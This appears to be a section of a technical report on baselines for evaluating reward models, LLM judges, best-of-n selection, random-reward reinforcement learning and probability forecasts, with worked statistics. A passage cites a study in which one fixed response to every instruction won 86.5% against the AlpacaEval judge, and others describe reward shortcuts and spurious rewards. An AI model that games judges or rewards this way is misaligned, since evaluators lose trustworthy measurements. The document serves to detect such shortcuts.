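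Wang and colleagues changed the weights of the training pairs to make the Gemma reward model less sensitive to style. On RM-Bench, the hard score rose by 14.2 points and the easy score fell by 14.0, leaving the average almost the same. They calculated the weights from the model's losses on this same benchmark, so the gain on the hard split isn't a held-out result. On RewardBench 2, which is a more independent check, the score fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. A high hard score alone wouldn't prove success, because a rule that always prefers the plainer style gets 100% on that split. The debiased model still does better on the easy split than on the hard one, so it hasn't developed the opposite bias.

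Norman and colleagues measured length bias in judges as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers. These values are surprisingly small, because with 2,391 independent pairs, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction. It would be worth recalculating the correlations from the individual verdicts before anyone stops checking judges for length bias.

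### Shortcuts in the first RewardBench

Later authors identified several ways to do well on the first RewardBench without judging answers well. Liu and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this kind often take the preferred answer from a strong language model and the rejected one from a weaker model, so a reward model can succeed by recognizing the stronger model's style. Tan and colleagues note that the best models reached 97% on the reasoning questions, and suspect that some reward models had trained on the same material. Malik and colleagues add that the prompts came from existing evaluations. For their own benchmark, they took about 70% of the prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots.

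RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly avoid the first shortcut by having one model write both answers. In JudgeBench this introduces a different bias, because the pairs come from questions that the writing model answers correctly only some of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% when judging pairs written by GPT-4o but 44.8% on pairs it had written itself. A fair comparison of judges therefore needs pairs written by a model that isn't among them.

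### Rules that ignore the prompt or the answer

To test whether a reward model uses the prompt at all, an evaluator can delete the prompt or replace it with one from another item, then rescore the same answers. The meaning of a high score depends on the questions. In the Focus domain of RewardBench 2, the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt, so a scorer without the original prompt should do no better than chance. In the Factuality domain, a scorer can legitimately do well without the prompt because some errors, such as false statements about history, are wrong regardless of the question.

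The shortcut is less obvious in Precise Instruction Following. A scorer that never sees the condition can't check whether an answer follows it, for example by avoiding the letter u. But only one of the four answers meets the condition, so the scorer could pick the odd one out, in this case the only answer without a u. This would fail with two answers, because each would be equally different from the other.

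Some baselines don't use the answer's text either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared judges that rate texts on separate criteria, such as helpfulness or correctness. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot replies, a constant predictor that ignores the reply matched the human rating 60.0% of the time. Only one of the seven judge configurations did better, at 63.1%, and the others scored between 39.2% and 55.3%. On a set of long answers to questions, a baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68.1%, and no judge's score differed significantly from that.

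A judge that does worse than the constant predictor can still be useful. It may rank replies in a sensible order but match few human ratings because it is stricter than the raters. On HelpSteer2, one group of four judges averaged 0.31 on a chance-corrected scale of agreement with the human ratings, where any constant predictor gets 0. The constant predictor is the right baseline when the exact ratings matter, but the chance-corrected figure is more relevant for comparing replies.

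A fixed response can also replace the model that writes the answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to a reference model's. In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that giving the same response to every instruction achieved a win rate of 86.5%, even after the benchmark's correction for length.

Some later benchmarks rely less on a judge's preference. RewardBench 2 uses people or programs to check answers in several domains, although its Factuality labels come from agreement between two language models. Rao and Callison-Burch also publish the scores of their constant baselines beside those of the judges. These changes help when the judge or reward model is being tested, but they don't protect a leaderboard where a judge scores competitors' submissions. Operators of such a leaderboard should enter a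 few constant responses and check that they finish last.

### Cohen's kappa

The chance-corrected scale in the HelpSteer2 example is a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered ratings. Plain kappa has the same form as the adjusted metrics discussed earlier:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement between a judge and the human labels, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The null model for pₑ keeps how often the judge gives each verdict but assigns the verdicts to items at random. With two equally common labels, pₑ is 0.5 however often the judge picks each one, so kappa is twice the accuracy minus one.

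Norman and colleagues report a large gap between agreement and kappa for all their judges on MT-Bench. These are the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Benchmark | Agreement | Kappa | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.698 |
| RewardBench | 0.956 | 0.898 | 0.912 |

The RewardBench figures nearly fit the formula. On balanced pairs, kappa is 2a − 1, where a is accuracy, so the gap between accuracy and kappa is the error rate, 1 − a. The gap adds no information beyond accuracy, and kappa ranks the judges in the same order. Norman and colleagues attribute the smaller gap on RewardBench to its distribution of labels, but the judges also make fewer errors there, which would shrink the gap anyway.

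MT-Bench is different because its human raters could also declare a tie. Norman and colleagues describe the three labels as balanced and put chance agreement at about 1/3. An agreement of 0.849 would then give a kappa of 0.77, which makes the gap to 0.511 even harder to explain. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 0.69, which is too high for three balanced labels.

The agreement of 0.849 and the kappa of 0.511 probably cover different comparisons. The agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If people call 15.5% of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between the two options, and the judge never calls a tie, its agreement over all comparisons is 0.845 × 0.849, or 0.717. Chance agreement is half of 0.845, or 0.42, which gives a kappa of 0.51. The true share of ties may differ, since the judge may also call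 some, but a moderate number is enough to explain the gap. If so, much of the gap comes from how the judge handles ties, and the rest comes from correcting for chance.

A much smaller study, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), fits the formula for balanced pairs. Two OpenAI judges agreed on 76% of 29 tasks, with a kappa of 0.51, and the formula gives 2 × 0.76 − 1 = 0.52. This kappa measures agreement between the two judges, so it would be high even if both made the same mistakes.

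Kappa can also be zero for an excellent judge. Norman and colleagues found that a standard way of loading the first RewardBench for judges always puts the preferred answer first, so the human label is "first" for every item. If a judge picks the first answer 95% of the time, its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.95, and its kappa is 0. Accuracy is no more informative, because a judge that always picks the first answer gets 100%. After Norman and colleagues randomized the order for each item, the 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

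Repeating the same question can't reveal this kind of position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. When Norman and colleagues ran Qwen 3 8B several times on MT-Bench, it gave almost identical verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both positions.

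The chance level of a repeatability measure depends on the number of runs. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times and defined the flip rate as the share of runs that disagreed with the most common verdict. The average flip rate was 13.6%, and he treats 50% as random behavior. But 50 fair coin tosses rarely split exactly 25 to 25. The less common side averages 22.2 tosses, so the chance level is 44%. With three runs it would be only 25%, and a judge that chose by coin toss would appear consistent 75% of the time.

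## Baselines for a reward model that selects answers or trains a model

A reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers isn't enough to show how useful the model is for best-of-n selection, where it picks one of n answers sampled from a language model, or for supplying rewards in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly half the time. A reward model ranks 90% of the wrong answers below every correct one, but it overrates some feature of the other 10% and ranks them above every correct one. Its pairwise accuracy is 90%. With four samples, its top choice is correct 77% of the time. With 16 samples this falls to 44%, and with 64 to 4%, because a large sample nearly always contains an overrated answer. A random pick would be correct 50% of the time for any number of samples. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) also warns that drawing more samples can make the selected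 answer worse when the reward model is inaccurate.

### Random pick, majority vote and ceiling

For best-of-n selection, the null model picks one of the sampled answers at random. Its expected accuracy is the average pass rate, the share of sampled answers that are correct. The ceiling is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. Majority vote, which picks the most common final answer, is a strong baseline that needs no reward model.

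The table shows these figures for 100 problems with four samples each, if all the wrong answers to a problem are different.

| Correct samples | Problems | Random pick | Majority vote | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 25 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 25 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 0 | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100 | 43.75% | 56.25% | 75% |

With one correct sample, all four answers tie and the vote is a random pick. A reward model that selects a correct answer for 55% of the problems closes 11.25/31.25, or 36%, of the gap between random picking and the ceiling. Shuffling its rewards within each problem gives a null standard deviation of 3.3 points, so its 11.25-point lead over random picking is unlikely to be luck. But it scores below majority vote, which closes 40% of the gap. With only 100 problems, the 1.25-point difference is too small to show that voting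 is better, but the result gives a developer no reason to replace voting with this reward model.

A reward model must be fairly good to match the vote here. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that orders 75% of pairs correctly ranks a correct answer above a wrong one at odds of 3 to 1. It then picks a correct answer 75% of the time when two of the four samples are correct and 50% of the time when one is, which gives exactly 56.25% overall.

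Majority vote is weaker when the language model keeps making the same mistake. If all the wrong answers to each problem were identical, voting would score 37.5%, less than picking an answer at random. The ceiling can be misleadingly high because it counts lucky guesses. On multiple-choice questions with four options, 16 random guesses include the correct option 99% of the time.

The ceiling also depends on n. It never falls as n grows, while the random score stays the same. With only two of the four samples per problem, the ceiling in the example would be 58% instead of 75%. The share of the gap that a reward model closes is therefore comparable only at the same n. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on applying rules to cases, reports both baselines for subsets of up to 16 candidates.

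Some tasks have no correct answer, only scores from a judge. For these, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) subtracts the average score of all the candidates, which is the expected score of a random pick, before comparing two reward models. The comparison then doesn't depend on where the judge's scale starts. But it is a ratio of the two models' gains over a random pick, so it can look impressive even when both gains are very small.

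A task's name can suggest the wrong null. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "Best-of-N" for a task that requires ranking up to four answers in full. With four answers, a random order is correct 4.2% of the time, whereas a random pick finds the best answer 25% of the time. A reward model that always put the best answer first and ordered the other three at random would select perfectly but score only 16.7% on this task.

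### A published comparison with voting

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) compares selection methods on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 128 samples per problem. The paper's own method draws many small subsets of the samples, takes the highest-scored answer from each, and returns the most common of these answers. The figures are percentages of problems solved, with standard errors of about 1.1 points.

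| Language model | Reward model | Best-of-128 | Majority vote | Majority of the bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ArmoRM | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRM | 56.7 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | ArmoRM | 52.2 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM | 55.0 | 52.9 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | ArmoRM | 60.6 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GRM | 64.0 | 66.4 | 70.0 |

Voting beat ordinary best-of-128 selection in five of the six rows, although its lead with Gemma and ArmoRM is within the noise. Results on other data were closer. With Qwen and GRM, best-of-128 beat voting by 0.5 to 1.5 points on three other collections and lost to it by 3.5 points on chemistry questions.

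These reward models lose to the vote on their own, but the combined method beats voting in every row, by 2 to 5 points, so the rewards contain information that the vote counts lack. Developers who can count final answers should therefore test the reward model both against voting and in combination with it. Voting isn't available for essays and other tasks without a short final answer, so the random pick becomes the main baseline.

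### Random rewards as the null for training

Reinforcement learning gives each of a language model's answers a reward and trains the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. GRPO, a common method, compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become 1, −1, 1 and −1.

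Comparing the trained model with the untrained one measures everything that training changed, including style and format. To isolate the effect of the reward signal, the evaluator needs a null model trained the same way but with random rewards.

The best-known demonstration is *Spurious Rewards*, published in 2025 by Shao, Li and colleagues. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points over the untrained model, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Correct rewards therefore added only 7.7 points over random rewards. Shao and colleagues also found that spurious rewards often produced no gain on other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and they advise testing training methods on several families.

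The same null applies when the rewards appear only in the prompt. *TR-ICRL* (2026) has a model retry questions after reading messages that rate its earlier attempts. With spurious messages, Qwen2.5-7B still beat the plain baseline but generally scored below the version with real ratings. Part of the apparent benefit of the ratings therefore came from retrying or from receiving any feedback at all.

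### Why random rewards can help

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never does, because it would have to rise to 1.08. This difference could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning by writing code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the paper, reports that the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and that accuracy rose with it.

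Contamination is a rival explanation for the gains from random rewards, since training may make the model recite remembered answers more reliably. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark.

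*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family too, and argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain them. It points instead to the model's starting accuracy. If a coin toss decides which answers to reward, a fifth of the rewarded answers are wrong for a model that is right 80% of the time, and four-fifths are wrong for a model that is right 20% of the time. This difference seems to explain why random rewards are less harmful to strong models, but it explains less well why they help.

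*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Each explanation may be right for some models. In any case, a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

### The mean and the best run

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied random rewards on OLMo-2 7B, which has many published training checkpoints. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model was unlikely to have memorized the answers, though its training data included similar exercises.

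One experiment compared the checkpoint at the end of general pre-training with one trained on a further five billion tokens of a more specialized data mixture. Each checkpoint wrote answers to 500 problems, and coin tosses decided the rewards. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, with 16 runs per combination. Each run of one checkpoint was paired with a run of the other that used the same answers and rewards. The medians in the table come from the published scores of the individual runs.

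| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Median after | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 11.5% | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 19.0% | 57.0% |

The run that reached 80% is not typical of its condition. Nine of the 16 runs in that condition ended below the starting accuracy, and without the best run the mean gain would be 0.4 points. The condition with the largest mean gain, 13.7 points, had a lower maximum, so comparing only the best runs would rank these two conditions in the wrong order.

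Mao and colleagues conclude that starting accuracy can't fully explain the gains, because the later checkpoint gained more on average even when both checkpoints learned from the same wrongly rewarded answers. The evidence is only suggestive. Only one of their six planned tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and it showed that the later checkpoint changed more in either direction, not that it improved more. The experiment also reused stored answers, whereas *Exploration vs Exploitation* discusses models that learn from their own newly generated answers.

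Their results are clearer evidence that clipping is not necessary for random rewards to produce gains. In an earlier set of 30 random-reward runs, no token's probability moved outside the clipping limits, yet five runs gained more than ten points and one gained 69.5.

The measured gains also depend on how the evaluator extracts answers. The earlier checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another, and the scorer could take a number from this extra text as the answer. When the scorer ignored text after the first invented question, the checkpoint's accuracy before training rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. After training it averaged 29% or 21%, depending on whose answers it had learned from, so its small gains became large losses. The untrained model therefore needs a fair evaluation too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed several claims about reinforcement learning, including that of Shao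 and colleagues. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a standard prompt, such as one with worked examples.

### What a random-reward arm can show

Training runs with random rewards show how much of a gain doesn't require information about which answers are correct. In ordinary training, where the model learns from its own new answers, the later OLMo-2 checkpoint averaged 99.4% accuracy over four runs with correct rewards and 40.3% over eight with random ones. The correct-reward mean was 86 points above the untrained model's accuracy and 59 points above the random-reward mean. The 59-point difference is the better estimate of how much the information in the rewards contributed, but it is approximate because the random-reward runs also had a small extra term in their training loss.

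Comparing correct rewards with the best random run, which reached 77.5%, is unfair because the evaluator can identify that run only by checking its answers. Choosing it uses information about correctness that the random rewards were supposed to exclude. Correct rewards would seem to add only 22 points in this comparison.

If random rewards do as well as a reward model's, the experiment doesn't show that the reward model's rewards carry useful information. They may still be useful on another model or a newer benchmark, where random rewards achieve less. If the reward model does clearly better, its rewards carry some useful information, but not necessarily about correctness. Shao and colleagues gained 16.4 points on MATH-500 by rewarding only the format of the answer. An evaluator can check for such shortcuts by adding a training run that rewards length or format alone.

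Coin tosses also change how much training takes place. GRPO makes no update from a group of answers that all get the same reward. If a model is right 2.5% of the time and writes four answers per question, correct rewards are identical in about 90% of groups, while coin-toss rewards are identical in 12.5%. Shuffling the real rewards among the answers to each question avoids this difference, because it keeps the number of rewarded answers per question and breaks only the link between reward and answer. Shuffling still concentrates training on questions that the model sometimes gets right, so this null tests a narrower claim than the coin toss.

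### How many runs are enough

Results of training with random rewards vary so much that a small set of runs can include no large gains even when other runs do. OLMo-2's last mid-training checkpoint had an accuracy of 20.5% before this training, and the first eight runs on ordinary problems ended at 23.5% or less. Another 24 runs included three that ended at 38%, 75.5% and 78%. The mean final accuracy over all 32 runs was 14%, below the starting accuracy.

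If three of every 32 runs produce gains of this size, a set of eight runs will include none about 45% of the time. An evaluator needs 31 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Mao and colleagues calculate that the true success rate could be as high as 37% even when none of eight runs succeeds.

Estimating the value of a reward signal requires comparing means, so the number of runs needed depends on the spread and the size of the difference. In the shared-answer experiment, the final accuracies of the later checkpoint had standard deviations of 16 and 21 points. If both arms have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 20-point difference with 80% probability takes about 16 runs per arm, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 63. These figures are rough because the results are far from normally distributed. The 59-point difference between correct and random rewards was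 clear with eight random-reward runs, even though their standard deviation was 33 points.

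## Baselines for calibrated scores

A random ranking is the right null when only the order of the scores matters, but it is too weak when people read the scores as probabilities. A detector can far outperform its own shuffled scores and still give worse probabilities than always predicting the base rate.

### What shuffled forecasts score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, of which 100 are positive. Forecaster A gives 200 items a probability of 0.4, and 80 of these are positive. It gives the other 800 items a probability of 0.025, and 20 of these are positive. Forecaster B doubles every probability, to 0.8 and 0.05. This keeps the items in the same order, so both forecasters have an AUROC of 0.833.

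To find the chance level of the Brier score, take a forecast f and assign it to a random item. The item is positive with probability π, the base rate, so the expected squared error is π(1−f)² + (1−π)f², which equals π(1−π) + (f−π)². Averaging over all the forecasts gives

expected Brier score after shuffling = π(1−π) + Var(f) + (mean f − π)².

The first term is the score of a constant forecast at the base rate. The other two are the variance of the forecasts and the squared gap between their mean and the base rate. Neither can be negative, so shuffled forecasts never do better than the constant on average.

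| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Expected score after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.833 | 0.0675 | 0.1125 |
| B | 0.833 | 0.1000 | 0.1900 |
| Always 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |

B easily beats shuffled versions of its own forecasts. Shuffling puts an average of 20 positives among the 200 high forecasts, with a standard deviation of 3.8, while B's actual forecasts put 80 there. A permutation test would therefore give B a tiny p-value, even though B's Brier score is worse than the constant forecast's.

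Beating the constant is much harder than beating the shuffled forecasts. The Brier score equals its shuffled expectation minus twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes. The covariance comes from a decomposition by Yates, which *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) recommends as easier to understand than the better-known one below. To beat its own shuffled forecasts, a forecaster needs only a positive covariance, which means a higher average forecast for positives than for negatives. To beat the constant, twice the covariance has to exceed the penalty for spread and bias. A beats the constant because twice its covariance is 0.045 and its penalty is 0.0225, while B falls short with 0.09 against a penalty of 0.10.

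### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Murphy's decomposition from 1973 separates errors in the probabilities from the information in the grouping of the items. Let group k contain a share w of the items, all with forecast p, and let q be the share of the group that is positive. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the decomposition in two steps. The mean squared error within the group is (p−q)² + q(1−q). Averaged over the groups, the second part equals π(1−π) minus the weighted variance of the q values. The result is

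Brier score = Σw(p−q)² − Σw(q−π)² + π(1−π).

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability measures an error, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| B | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1000 |
| Always 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0900 |

A and B have the same resolution because they divide the items into the same two groups. Nearly all of B's reliability error comes from the items with a forecast of 0.8, only 40% of which are positive. The constant's score equals the uncertainty term, so a forecast beats the constant only if its resolution exceeds its reliability error. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives this as the condition for a useful forecast. B doesn't meet it, because its reliability error exceeds its resolution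 by 0.01.

The decomposition is exact when there are only two distinct forecasts. Continuous forecasts need bins, and sampling noise inflates both the reliability and resolution estimates when the bins hold few items.

### Log loss and skill scores

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the decomposition to every strictly proper scoring rule, for outcomes with any finite number of classes. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. For log loss, the uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate, −π ln π − (1−π) ln(1−π). The other two terms use Kullback–Leibler divergences instead of squared differences, as *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) shows alongside the Brier version. The divergence of p from q is q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).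 Replacing p with π gives a group's contribution to resolution.

A skill score expresses the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. A perfect forecast has a loss of 0 under both rules, so

skill = 1 − loss / reference loss.

| Forecaster | Brier skill | Log loss | Log loss after shuffling | Log-loss skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.228 | 0.424 | 0.30 |
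| B | −0.11 | 0.311 | 0.571 | 0.04 |
| Always 0.1 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

B does worse than the constant on the Brier score but better on log loss. Log loss gives relatively more credit for recognizing the 800 items that are very unlikely to be positive. These items account for 36% of the resolution under log loss and 20% under the Brier score. An evaluator who claims that a system is "worse than the base rate" therefore has to name the scoring rule, and should choose it before seeing the results.

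### Other forecasts without information

Published benchmarks use several different forecasts as "random" or "uninformed". Their scores differ a great deal when positives are rare.

| Forecast | Brier score | At a base rate of 10% | Log loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | π(1−π) | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| Always 0 | π | 0.10 | infinite |
| 1 with probability π, otherwise 0 | 2π(1−π) | 0.18 | infinite |
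| Always 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| A uniform random number from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The last two rows follow from the shuffling formula. A constant of 0.5 has no variance, so its score is π(1−π) + (0.5−π)², which is 1/4 for every base rate π. Uniform random numbers have the same mean but a variance of 1/12, so they score 1/3. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, lists 1/3 as the score of a random predictor. Always predicting the base rate never scores above 0.25, so a system can beat either of the last two baselines without any information about individual items. For example, when the base rate is 0.1, always predicting 0.1 has a skill of 0.64 relative to always predicting 0.5.

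For questions with more than two outcomes, evaluators often use Brier's original score, which sums over all outcomes. On that scale, *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) gives a score of 1 − 1/K for a uniform forecast over K outcomes, so the two-outcome value is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

The choice of baseline also affects how missing answers are scored. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains language models to search for evidence before forecasting, records a score of 0.25 whenever a model declines to answer. If half the events happen, a model that always answered with the base rate would get the same score. At a base rate of 10%, a model that declined every question would score far worse than one that always answered 0.1.

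Rescaling the Brier score doesn't stop a constant forecast from looking skilled. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. It is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Always answering 0.5 scores 50%, but always answering 0.1 scores 70% when 10% of events happen. The index ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier score does, but it isn't strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues corrected their original post on this point in March 2026. For a single question, the index equals one minus the absolute error, so a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance maximizes the expected index by answering 100%.

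### Reward models and ln 2

The Bradley–Terry model converts the raw rewards for two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first. That probability is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first reward minus the second. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers fit reward models by minimizing the log loss of these probabilities.

If the order of the two answers is arbitrary, the first one is preferred half the time. The base-rate forecast is then 0.5, with a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and a Brier score of 0.25. A reward model that gives every answer the same reward also has a log loss of 0.693, so a useful model should have a lower one.

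A reward model that is right on 70% of pairs and always 99% confident has a log loss of 0.7 × 0.010 + 0.3 × 4.605, or 1.39. This is twice the loss of a model that assigns 50% to every pair, which is ln 2, or 0.69. Yet the reward model's accuracy is well above chance, and its loss is lower than the 2.31 expected if the preferred labels were assigned by coin toss. With the same accuracy and a constant confidence of 70%, its loss would be 0.61. Its loss exceeds ln 2 once its confidence is above about 86%.

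Rescaling the rewards can create or remove this problem. In the earlier example with four prompts, the preferred answers led by 1.2, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.7, which gives a log loss of 0.61, slightly better than the baseline of 0.693. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the pairwise accuracy at 75% but raises the log loss to 1.83. A poor log loss is therefore not a reason to reject a reward model that only has to pick the best of several answers.

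The base rate is 0.5 only if the preferred item comes first in half of the pairs. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the preferred item always comes second, so the label is always 1 and a constant forecast of 1 would get a perfect score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids this problem by adding a reversed copy of every pair, with the opposite label, before measuring calibration. The copies contain no new information, so significance tests should still count each pair once.

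### Testing a difference in loss

To test whether a forecaster beats a constant forecast, the evaluator subtracts the constant forecast's loss from the forecaster's loss on each item. The mean of these differences is the gap between the two scores, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of items. A permutation test of the labels can't show whether the forecaster beats the constant forecast, because its null hypothesis is that forecasts and outcomes are unrelated.

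| Comparison | Mean difference in Brier loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A minus the constant | −0.0225 | 0.0043 |
| B minus the constant | +0.0100 | 0.0098 |
| A minus B | −0.0325 | 0.0059 |

A is clearly better than both the constant and B. B is worse than the constant by only about one standard error, so 1,000 items aren't enough to show a real difference. On log loss, B is better than the constant by 0.014, with a standard error of 0.025. B therefore ranks below the constant under one scoring rule and above it under the other, but neither result rules out a tie.

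An evaluator can also bootstrap the differences, keeping related items together, such as several questions about one election.

### A benchmark of prediction-market questions

In forecasting benchmarks, language models give probabilities for events whose outcomes are known by the time of scoring. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) used 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They gave six models only the text of each question, without search or market prices. The table covers questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025. The skill scores are calculated from the published Brier scores.

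| Model | Brier score | Constant base rate | Skill against base rate | Skill against always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.08 | 0.06 |

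Even the smallest model appears to have some skill compared with always predicting 0.5, but it does worse than always predicting the base rate, which doesn't require reading the questions. Li and colleagues conclude that the Claude models barely beat the base rate. Their conclusion applies to models working from memory, the newest of which predates the current generation.

The constant used a reference rate calculated from the same questions the models had to forecast, which nobody could have known beforehand. A rate b from past data would instead score π(1−π) + (b−π)². The published uncertainty terms imply that about 37% of the questions resolved by the end of 2024 had the rarer outcome, compared with 31% of the later ones. If "yes" was rarer in both periods, the earlier rate would have scored about 0.219 on the later questions. The extra 0.003 is small compared with the Claude models' lead,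 but it would increase Qwen 32B's lead of 0.006 by half.

Claude Opus (version unspecified) had a skill score of 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.10 on the later ones. Its Brier score improved from 0.207 to 0.193, but the uncertainty term in the decomposition also fell, from 0.233 to 0.215. On the later questions, reliability was 0.012 and resolution was 0.034, so perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score only to 0.181. Most of the distance from a perfect score therefore reflects a lack of information about individual events rather than poor calibration.

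Li and colleagues compared models through paired differences on the questions both had answered. Qwen 32B beat the 7B version by 0.024, with a 95% interval from 0.014 to 0.035. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.1 by 0.009, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017, but the interval would include zero after a correction for the five comparisons they made. Sonnet 4.6 showed no gain over Sonnet 4.5, although 480 of the shared questions had resolved between Sonnet 4.5's cutoff and January 2026, when Sonnet 4.6's training data ended. To compare a model with the base rate, they checked only whether the score of a constant base-rate prediction fell outside the model's interval. A paired test would be better there too, because the constant's score also varies from sample to sample.

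They also report that Brier scores vary more between subjects than between the Claude models. Sonnet 4.5's scores range from 0.126 on weather to 0.195 on sports. Without each subject's base rate, we can't tell from these figures where the model is more skilful, because weather questions may just have had more lopsided outcomes.

### Base rates for separate groups

A reference with a separate base rate for each group is harder to beat. On the earlier mixture of two websites with base rates of 40% and 5%, a single constant scores 0.174, while two separate constants score 0.144. Merkle and Hartman (2018) make the related point in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the Brier score decomposition generally assumes all the forecasts concern the same kind of event.

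On KalshiBench, the choice of baseline determines whether any model shows skill. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five language models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, 40% of which resolved "yes". Forecasting 40% for every question gives a Brier score of 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model to beat that, with 0.227. A stricter baseline, which forecasts the published "yes" rate for each question's category, would have scored about 0.224, slightly better than Claude.

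But that reference has an unfair advantage, because it fits a separate rate to the test questions in each of 13 categories, and some categories have fewer than ten questions. A forecaster who knew each category's true rate would score about 0.234 on average. Claude would beat that forecaster by about 0.007, roughly half its margin over the single constant. Nobody knows the true rates, so rates from Kalshi's earlier questions would be the practical reference.

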